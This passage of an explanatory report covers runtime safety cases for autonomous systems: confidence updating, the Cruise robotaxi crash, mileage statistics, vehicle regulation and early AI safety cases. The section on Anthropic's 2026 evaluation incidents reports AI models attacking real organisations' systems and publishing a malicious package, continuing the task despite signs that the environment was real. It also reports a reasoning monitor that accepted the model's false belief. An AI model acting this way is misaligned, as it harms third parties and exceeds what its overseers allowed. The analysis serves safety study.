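where ω is the existing opinion about the claim, ω_SPI the opinion from the new window and ω′ the result. The symbol ⊕ stands for adding the new evidence to the old. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so that evidence of violations becomes a challenge to the claim. The symbol ⊠ then applies this challenge by moving some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Uncertainty stays the same in this second step.

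If the robot has 40 clean weeks followed by a ten-week window with 2 violations, the window's own disbelief is 2/12, or about 0.17. Adding the window's evidence to the earlier evidence gives the same belief as before, 0.92. If the challenge then moves a fraction of this belief equal to the window's disbelief over to disbelief, belief drops to 0.77 and disbelief rises to 0.19. The robot then needs 104 clean weeks to bring belief back to 0.92.

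The result is no longer a probability estimate, so a belief of 0.77 does not mean that the claim has a 77% chance of being true. Herd and colleagues accept this because they care more about reacting promptly. The size of the penalty also depends on the length of the window, so engineers need a reason for the length they choose. If the makers used two-week windows and both violations fell in the last one, the same 50 weeks would give a belief of 0.46.

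### A test with traffic cones

Herd and colleagues tried the rule on software that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of about 0.96 and almost no uncertainty, so they added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

The software then ran in a driving simulator. A monitor checked ten camera frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the software missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. In one drive, the software missed several cones, probably because some were hidden from view, and belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations. After a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because there were few observations.

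The rule behaved as intended, but it would be harder to apply in a real car, which, unlike the simulator, has no record of every cone's position and so cannot count the cones it has missed. It would need an indirect sign of a miss, such as a disagreement between its camera and another sensor. The published monitor also counts a frame with no cones nearby as a success, so driving along an empty road strengthens the belief that the software detects cones. The method assumes that windows are independent, although successive frames show nearly the same scene. Herd and colleagues plan to account for this dependence, and they suggest letting uncertainty grow over time when no new evidence arrives.

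### Software that re-evaluates the argument

Updating a whole argument requires software that can find the evidence behind each claim. In a GSN diagram, a solution may only name a report. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard from the Object Management Group, defines a data format in which evidence can point to the file or model it comes from. Wei and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper on the standard that writers can also define their terms in a shared vocabulary, state claims in a formal language and mark counter-arguments. Tools can convert existing GSN diagrams to the format, and the DEIS project used it as the basis for Digital Dependability Identities.

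In *ACCESS*, Wei and colleagues use this format to keep an assurance case up to date during development and operation. Engineers attach a rule to a piece of evidence, and software runs the rule and marks the evidence if the rule fails. During development, the rule may check that a design model still contains a certain transition or that a computer-checked proof still passes. When Wei and colleagues inserted an error into a proof, the software marked the evidence that depended on it.

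During operation, the assurance case was connected to data from a simulated underwater vehicle. Every 50 milliseconds, the software checked whether the vehicle's readings about nearby obstacles were within plausible ranges. If a reading was out of range, the related part of the argument became invalid. The software only reported this result and was not allowed to control the vehicle, whose own controller decided whether to stop.

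The published rule does not check when a reading arrived. All readings are set to zero before the vehicle sends any data, and zero lies within every range, so a sensor that has never sent anything would pass. A conditional safety certificate would treat the missing value as false. Engineers could easily add a check on the age of the data, but only if they anticipated the problem. A sensor stuck on a plausible value would be harder to catch.

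*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the assurance case to the ground control system that operators already use to monitor remote vehicles, so the software does not have to run on the vehicle.

### Linking formal verification to the argument

The continuous assurance framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2025 applies formal verification to the same problem. For the framework's design stage, they built a tool called PRISM2GSN. When an engineer edits and saves the list of properties that the nuclear inspection robot should have, the tool reruns PRISM and writes a new GSN argument. Each property becomes a sub-claim, with PRISM's result as its evidence. One property is the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, and another is that a critical radiation level always triggers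 the emergency mode.

Engineers then add tags by hand, for example to record which monitor checks a claim and how much renewing the evidence would cost. After a software update, the planned system would use these tags to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain ones. Engineers would decide what to renew first based on cost and importance for safety.

The top claim of the generated argument is only that the model has the listed properties. If the real robot takes wrong turns more often than the model assumes, the argument can be fully up to date, but its risk estimate can still be wrong. Only the planned monitoring could detect this error.

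### Graydon and Holloway's criticism of numerical confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. The nine included an earlier technique by Denney, Pai and Habli, and one that used the division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that underlies subjective logic.

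Many of the failures occurred because good evidence outweighed bad. In one example, the technique scored the safety argument for a system with 21 hazards at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the hazard was still present, the score fell only to 0.77, so an engineer who relied on it might never investigate the hazard.

They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it. The score fell to 0.08. How finely engineers divide up hazards is largely a matter of choice, so it should have little effect on confidence.

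With another technique, Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards. Reducing it from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. Few people with so little confidence in a hazard analysis would be 86% sure that the system was safe.

There was little evidence in favour of the techniques. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one technique's results differed from the students' own assessments by roughly one step on a five-point scale, but the experimenters had used the same students' answers to set up the technique. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation of it.

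Graydon and Holloway expect defenders of a technique to reply that it may be right on average even if it fails in unusual cases. They accept this possibility but say that showing it would take controlled experiments or historical studies. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether equivalent arguments get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Defenders might also reply that decision-makers have nothing better. Graydon and Holloway answer that a number can be worse than a verbal judgement because people may trust it more than it deserves.

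Monitoring addresses one of their complaints, that the techniques rely on experts' guesses for input, by supplying better data in the form of counts from operation. But the robot's 48 weeks without a violation can outweigh its recent violations, much as good evidence about 20 hazards outweighs bad evidence about one. Immediate refutation reduces this effect for a single claim. Herd and colleagues did not test what happens when the result passes through a large argument.

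### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, defend a limited use of numbers to express confidence in a claim. They once calculated this confidence by multiplying the confidence in the claim's sub-claims. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend this method for general use, because the results always become very low near the top of a large argument.

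The new method considers whether a claim's sub-claims cover different situations or address the same concern in different ways. Suppose that testing and an automated analysis of the code each have a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If they tend to miss the same faults, that chance may be as high as 10%. Multiplying the two 90% confidence figures would give only 81% confidence that the fault is detected, as if adding the second method made the fault more likely to be missed.

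Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer to Graydon and Holloway is to calculate only after engineers have completed the logical checks and the search for defeaters that Assurance 2.0 requires. The bad evidence about one of the 21 hazards would stop the assessment before anyone calculated a score. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers afterwards, for example to decide how much evidence they can omit for a less critical component.

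They acknowledge that numbers can do harm, and cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals. But words can also mislead people, as happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion, when decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently.

This reply deals convincingly with hidden counter-evidence, but it does not show that the resulting figures are accurate. They still depend on people's estimates, and avoiding known counterexamples is a weaker test than the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for. The reply also depends on people examining the defeaters, which software that updates a figure every few seconds cannot do. It therefore supports using numbers as an aid for engineers more than as an automatic trigger.

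### Who may change the argument

Safety engineers have traditionally been wary of changing an argument after approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises their view that if an argument needs an update once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with. This wariness has some merit, because an assessor who approved one argument has not approved its revision. However, a false claim remains false if the operator refuses to update it.

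Software can record a new measurement, mark a claim as doubtful or impose a restriction that engineers approved in advance, such as a lower speed limit for the robot. Herd and colleagues suggest waiting to respond until a drop in confidence has lasted for a set time, so that the system does not switch back and forth. For a serious hazard, that wait could cancel the benefit of an immediate penalty, so engineers would have to justify the delay.

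A person usually has to find out why the data changed. A long stopping distance may be due to worn brakes, a wet floor or a faulty speed sensor, and each requires a different repair to the robot or change to the argument. Denney and Pai expect software to make some changes automatically and to turn others into tasks for engineers.

The assessor's role is less settled. Herd and colleagues think that regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries, with a record of violations and decisions, to a live stream of data. Summaries are practical, but they depend on thresholds that the operator may have chosen. If the operator raises the robot's limit from 1.2 to 1.5 metres, a week that had a violation under the old limit can be reported as having none, even though the robot's braking hasn't improved. It would therefore make sense for any looser threshold to need the assessor's approval, even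 if software and engineers handle the other updates.

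## Why safety arguments fail when the operating environment changes

Monitoring keeps a safety case up to date only if engineers have chosen the right facts to monitor and the monitors still work. A change in the operating environment can make those facts the wrong ones to monitor, stop the monitors from working, make a fail-safe action dangerous, or make old test results irrelevant. The table lists six things that a change could break in the safety argument for the warehouse robot.

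| What breaks | Example |
|---|---|
| An assumption that someone monitors | The floor gets wet, and a moisture sensor detects it |
| An assumption that nobody monitors | A new rack creates a blind corner |
| The structure of a model | Forklifts start pushing pallets into the robot's path, but its model includes only people |
| The robot's own sensing | Dust from building work covers the lens |
| The fail-safe action | The robot stops in front of a fire exit during an evacuation |
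| The relevance of past evidence | A night shift starts under dim lights, but all the trials took place by day |

### When a monitor detects the change

Contracts and dynamic safety cases work best when a monitor detects the change. If a sensor reports a wet floor, the robot can switch to its wet-floor contract, which engineers approved in advance, and slow down.

The system still has to respond before harm occurs. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes testing AI agents for "invalidation latency", in effect how long a system keeps relying on an assumption after it has become false. For the robot, this delay plus the time it needs to slow down must be shorter than the time until it could hit someone.

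A system that detects a change in its environment can respond only in ways its designers prepared. Neither of the robot's contracts applies on ice, so there it can only switch to its fail-safe configuration. Monitoring can also miss a hazard, since a moisture sensor may still report a dry floor after someone spills oil.

### A simulation with an internet connection

In 2026, a false assumption that nobody was checking caused real damage in security tests at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In these tests, a model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into the systems of real organisations instead. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open,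 and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew.

One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

Anthropic relied on the tests being isolated when it let a model attack whatever it could reach. It also relied on this isolation when it switched off the safeguards it puts on its released models, which it did to measure what the models could do without them. When the isolation failed, the attacks became real and nothing was in place to block them.

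The contract's assumption would be that no path leads to the internet, and its guarantee would be that no attack reaches a real system. Checking the connection directly would have revealed that it was open, but comparing this contract with others would not. Anthropic concludes that testing every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a conditional safety certificate, isolation would be runtime evidence, and no test could start until a program had tried to reach an outside address and failed.

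The false assumption went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the open connection in late July, when an incident at another company prompted it to search its records. In September, it reported another incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

The models came across plenty of evidence that the internet was real. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. Its researchers had shown separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the results that the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also replayed parts of the test with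 clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These experiments suggest that a system acting on an assumption can be a poor judge of whether the assumption still holds, so a monitor needs its own source of information. One of Anthropic's monitors read the model's reasoning and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checked the network connection could not have made that mistake.

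### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. The times below come from the redacted version of that analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
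|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in a Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends the command to brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
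| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) takes this as a reason to look beyond faults to functional insufficiencies as well, where the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A safety argument that covers only component failures would miss these cases.

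### When the model has the wrong structure

Before the crash, the Cruise car was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths showed that they might collide. But the planning software only checked whether either of them would get in the way of the Cruise car, not whether they might hit each other. More accurate speed estimates would not have helped, because the software's model did not include collisions between other road users.

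A simpler example shows why new parameter values cannot repair a model of this kind. Suppose a robot picks up crates, and its model gives every attempt the same chance of success, *p*, regardless of earlier attempts. If *p* is 0.8, the robot should pick up 96% of crates within two attempts. Now a supplier changes its packaging, and the robot can never grip 20 of every 100 crates. It picks up the other 80 at the first attempt, but its second attempts at the 20 all fail, so no single value of *p* fits both attempts.

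If the software updates *p* from first attempts only, it estimates 0.8 and still predicts 96%. If it uses all 120 attempts, it estimates 0.67 and predicts 89%. The true figure is 80%. No value of *p* fits both the first and second attempts, and more data would only narrow the uncertainty around a wrong prediction. ENTRUST would have the same problem, because it puts new numbers into a model whose structure engineers fixed before deployment.

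A safety performance indicator can reveal the problem if it measures the outcome as well as the parameter, for example the share of crates that the robot picks up within two attempts. Engineers would then see that the model was wrong, but they would still have to work out why and build a better one. Problems that involve rare events are harder to detect. Few cars ever encounter a pedestrian thrown into their lane, so an indicator might not reveal a problem with such cases for years.

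Engineers then have to imagine such events in advance. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through this kind of impact. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Analysts disagree about how much a better model would have changed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points to another figure in the same analysis: if the car had started to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in time. He also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, while she was crossing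 its lane. Its software had predicted that she would be gone before it arrived.

### When the change affects the sensors

The first collision also made the pedestrian harder to track. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise software began to lose track of her, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before its own impact. By then her body was mostly hidden from the laser scanners that the collision detection system relied on. The scanners detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the system calculated that she was at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

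The software had a cautious rule for part of this problem. After a collision, it treated anything that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. According to the analysis Cruise published, losing track of what the object was therefore made no difference to the car's response. The wrong position did affect the response, and the software had no rule for that error.

A conditional safety certificate has a similar limit. It guards against missing values, but the collision detection system reported a position that was plausible but wrong. To catch the error, the software would have needed a second source of data that the same event had not affected. One such source, a wide-angle camera on the left side, showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

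### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that recognises objects produces an output even for an image unlike any in its training data. Engineers can add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the rest, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. At ten images a second, there would be a false alarm about every two seconds.

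Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it seems, because successive images are nearly the same. An image can also look familiar when the situation is new. For example, when a person is under the car, the front camera's image may look like that of any other street.

It may be easier to detect the effects of a change than the change itself. The Cruise software never recognised that a person was under the car. But her body held the car back, which made a wheel spin, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds triggered the final stop. Without that stop, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This kind of detection, however, has to wait for an effect to occur. The mismatch triggered the stop four seconds after the car began to pull over, and the car took another three to come to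 rest.

Anthropic's results from 2026 give some support to monitoring actions and effects. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, a filter for hacking would have blocked all three, and a filter for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. Neither test depended on first establishing whether the environment was real. However, three incidents are a very small sample, and Anthropic already knew what the monitors had to find.

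### When the fail-safe action causes harm

Most safety arguments for autonomous vehicles include something like ENTRUST's fail-safe configuration, which car engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that the standard term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal.

After some collisions, Cruise's cars made an emergency stop and stayed where they were, but after those the software classified as less severe, they pulled over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. In this case, the software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

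The second error was in the car's digital map, which mislabeled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and had no need to move, but the software rejected its position because of the label. Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor and the wrong impact location the root cause.

The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Exponent comments that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

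Koopman concludes that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be under the car. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. The argument for moving quickly is that a stationary car can block traffic or emergency vehicles. The public had criticised Cruise for this, and Koopman suspects the criticism influenced the design.

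A contract could express his rule by giving the fail-safe action its own assumptions. The car may pull over only if it has evidence that nobody is in front of, beside or under it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. This would be safer after hitting a pedestrian, but standing still is not always safe, such as on a railway crossing. Each fallback needs an argument that covers the situations in which the software might use it, and engineers still have to decide what the car should do when it cannot determine which situation it is in.

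An error in a fail-safe action can also affect a whole fleet at once. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles because a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", according to the company's description quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise said this could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

### How many miles a safety record needs

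A long safety record covers situations that engineers did not think of, so it seems to avoid many of these problems, but for rare accidents it takes a very long time to build up. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

Suppose a car has a probability λ of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ. If this chance is only 5%, a record of *n* miles without a death shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. Solving for *n* gives

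*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − λ) ≈ 3/λ

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do better. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

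Less serious outcomes are more common, so fewer miles are needed to compare their rates. Human drivers are involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. The October crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, according to the law firm's report that Cruise filed alongside Exponent's. That distance provides some evidence about injuries but very little about deaths, because it is less than 2% of the 275 million miles needed to show a lower death rate.

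Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit. If the true rate equals that of human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. In a 2025 exchange among safety engineers, Derek Jones called that figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a regulator won't have data from those miles when deciding whether to allow 100,000 cars on the road.

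### What a change does to earlier miles

The calculation assumes that the car and how people use it stay the same. Strigini accepts that this is normally false but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

Suppose the company with 100 cars updates its driving software every three months, so each version drives about 5.5 million miles. If engineers counted only those miles, a quarter without a death would show that the death rate was below about 55 per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the human rate.

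Discarding all the earlier miles is usually too strict. A new icon on the passenger's screen, for example, doesn't affect the brakes. But keeping all the earlier miles can hide a new danger. Suppose a city introduces a new type of street, where the cars drive 1% of their miles and cause one death per million miles. This would add one death per 100 million miles to the overall rate, almost as many as human drivers cause on all roads together. To rule out such a rate on the new streets with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 3 million miles there, and therefore 300 million in total after the change, however many they had driven before it.

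Contracts can help engineers decide which evidence to keep. If engineers record the test conditions with every result, software can pick out the results that do not cover the new streets. It cannot detect whether an unrecorded condition also mattered. Dynamic safety cases can lower the weight of old evidence, as Herd and colleagues suggest in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, but how much to lower it is a matter of judgement.

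### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about the car except its mileage. But a company reviews the design, runs simulations and tests its cars on closed tracks before they reach the road. Strigini and his colleagues therefore ask how much road miles add to the confidence that engineers already have.

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial belief, like the method that Zhao and colleagues use for rare events, and assumes the worst case that fits it. Suppose engineers are confident to a degree θ that the death rate is no higher than ε, a rate well below the target *p*. The worst case is that the rate is either exactly ε or only just above *p*, since a car of the second kind is the unacceptable one most likely to produce a clean record. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the target is then at least

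θ/(θ + (1 − θ)*e*^(−(*p* − ε)*n*))

The table uses the human death rate as the target *p* and a tenth of it as ε.

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Confidence after 5 million miles | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.4% | 76 million |
| 50% | 51.2% | 300 million |
| 10% | 10.5% | 524 million |

With strong evidence beforehand, the cars need far fewer than 275 million miles, but five million miles add almost no confidence in any row. Strigini and Bev Littlewood reached a similar result for aircraft in 1993. When the target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' initial confidence.

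A change in the environment casts doubt on both the earlier miles and the initial confidence that this method relies on. If a new type of street reduced the engineers' confidence from 90% to 50%, the distance still to drive would rise from 76 million to 300 million miles. Strigini says that his group's later work accounts for changes to the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove. The result still depends heavily on how confident the engineers were before the cars drove at all, and that confidence has to come from the rest of the safety case.

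### Narrower operating domains

A company can avoid some changes by restricting the operational design domain. According to Diemert and Weber, companies typically enforce such limits by combining human supervision with automatic checks of the environment. The restriction also preserves evidence, because a company that keeps its cars on the streets where it tested them can keep relying on those tests. If it moves to a new city, it has to argue that they still apply.

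But companies have commercial reasons to expand. Before the crash, Cruise had looked into extending its service from San Francisco to Phoenix, Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

Restrictions work best for conditions that are easy to state and check, such as rain, darkness or a speed limit. The Cruise crash happened at an ordinary junction with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, on streets where the company had permission to operate. No practical restriction, short of keeping the cars away from pedestrians, would have excluded another driver hitting a pedestrian in the next lane.

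### Lifelong self-adaptation

A system could instead learn to deal with new conditions as they arise. In 2022, Omid Gheibi and Danny Weyns proposed lifelong self-adaptation for controllers that use machine learning. Such a controller learns from past data which configurations work well, and its predictions get worse when new data differ from that past data. Gheibi and Weyns add a software layer above the controller that collects data about the system and its environment, compares them with previously identified situations to detect new ones, and then updates the controller's learning models. They tested the approach in two case studies in which the incoming data drifted away from the controller's training data.

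This could help when a change, even one that engineers did not foresee, makes a learned model inaccurate, but it does not produce a safety argument for the updated model. An update that affects safety would be a Type III adaptation in Diemert and Weber's scheme. The layer also needs time to collect data about the new situation, and the Cruise car had 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's collision and its own.

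## Who reviews safety cases for automated vehicles and AI models

The independent reviewer of a car's safety case may be a colleague from another department, a hired assessor or a government authority. For an AI model, the reviewer is usually someone the developer invites. Reviewers also differ in what they are allowed to see, whether they can make the company revise its argument, and whether they can stop the company from going ahead.

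### What ISO 26262 and UL 4600 require

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers harm caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazardous event on severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means that people can hardly avoid the harm). The sum of the three numbers determines the integrity level. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

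Suppose a car's automatic brakes fail to respond to a pedestrian in city traffic. The injury could be fatal (S3) and the situation is common (E4). If at least 90% of drivers would brake in time themselves, controllability is C2 and the three ratings add up to 9, so the brakes need level C. In a car without a driver, nobody can step in, so controllability becomes C3 and the same brakes need level D.

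The maker compiles a safety case from the documents this work produces. At level D, its assessor must be independent of the department that developed the system, with separate management, resources and authority to release the product, but may work for the same company.

ISO 26262 does not cover systems that work as designed but have an inadequate design. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these. Koopman interprets the Cruise crash as a case of this kind.

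UL 4600, a standard that Koopman helped to write, appeared in 2020 and applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the writers of the safety case have to consider, from sensor failures to maintenance and the behaviour of bystanders. Makers also have to define safety performance indicators, audit their own work and obtain an independent assessment. The standard sets no minimum mileage or pass mark for driving. The assessor checks the safety case against the standard, which is a narrower task than certifying that the vehicle is safe.

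With every method so far, engineers cannot argue about a hazard they never thought of. The lists help with hazards that somebody else has already thought of. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

### Aurora's safety case

Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

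- The vehicle is proficient, meaning that it drives safely when nothing is broken.
- It is fail-safe, so it remains safe when something breaks.
- The company keeps improving it by finding and resolving safety problems.
- It is resilient to foreseeable misuse and to events that nobody can avoid.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

The fifth claim has no counterpart in the argument for the warehouse robot. It covers, for example, how the company is run and whether staff can report problems, which mattered a great deal in the Nimrod's case.

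Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its approach to safety cases in a 2023 paper. The approach sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. The paper explains how the company argues but doesn't include the test results or an outside assessor's findings, so readers can object to the structure of the argument but cannot check whether it is true.

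In spring 2025, Aurora announced that its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston was complete, and the trucks began carrying freight with nobody on board. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for one, as the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the truck did not need an observer to be safe. The request came from a business partner because federal regulators had no procedure for accepting or rejecting the safety case.

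### Why vehicle regulators ask for an argument

A regulator that must decide before the cars go on sale cannot practically rely on a driving record instead, because collecting one would take too long. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours (3/10⁻⁷) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 34 years.

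Under the EU regulation, a national authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management system and has the vehicle tested. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the vehicles perform in service. The regulation, as adopted in 2022, allowed only small production series.

The United Nations has since produced similar rules for a much larger group of countries. This took roughly ten years, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the January draft by the law firm Sidley. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. There are two versions of the rules because not all countries regulate cars the same way.

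UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no direct effect on manufacturers, because each country must first put it into its own law.

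The January draft requires the system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case for the whole driving task, according to the summary *ADS* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. They also need a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, which auditors must check, UN News (2026) reports. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs.

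This gives the approval authority more to judge. Any two authorities would read the result of a braking test the same way, but they may well disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Governments have agreed to require safety cases but have not fully agreed on how to assess them. The UN's working groups have drafted a guidance document that explains the requirements without adding any, and a version went to the forum's November session. In October, the European Commission still listed testing a safety case's suitability and generating evidence among the items that need further work. At least two more rounds of amendments are planned.

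### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle as self-driving. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. The standard is again at least that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves later regulations to specify the evidence required. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads by making safety and approval requirements uniform.

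The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, and a more serious crime if somebody is then killed or badly injured. These offences matter because a reviewer works mostly from what the company supplies. Cruise, for example, omitted from a report to the US regulator NHTSA that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and later paid a criminal fine for it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, none of which tests whether software can drive. NHTSA can later investigate and demand a recall. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would give it more information, including an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management processes. A paper that NHTSA submitted to the UN's working group in October 2026 lists "Safety Case" as a potential chapter.

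| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Who checks before the vehicle is in use |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period ends in January 2027 | A national approval authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted, but countries must put it into their own law | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | A national approval authority |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full effect planned for 2027 | The transport secretary |
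| US federal rules | Proposals on safety cases only | The manufacturer |

### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers face a similar problem, because testing cannot show in advance that a new model will never contribute to a disaster. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for an advanced model's safety into four kinds. Developers can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, or that AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe.

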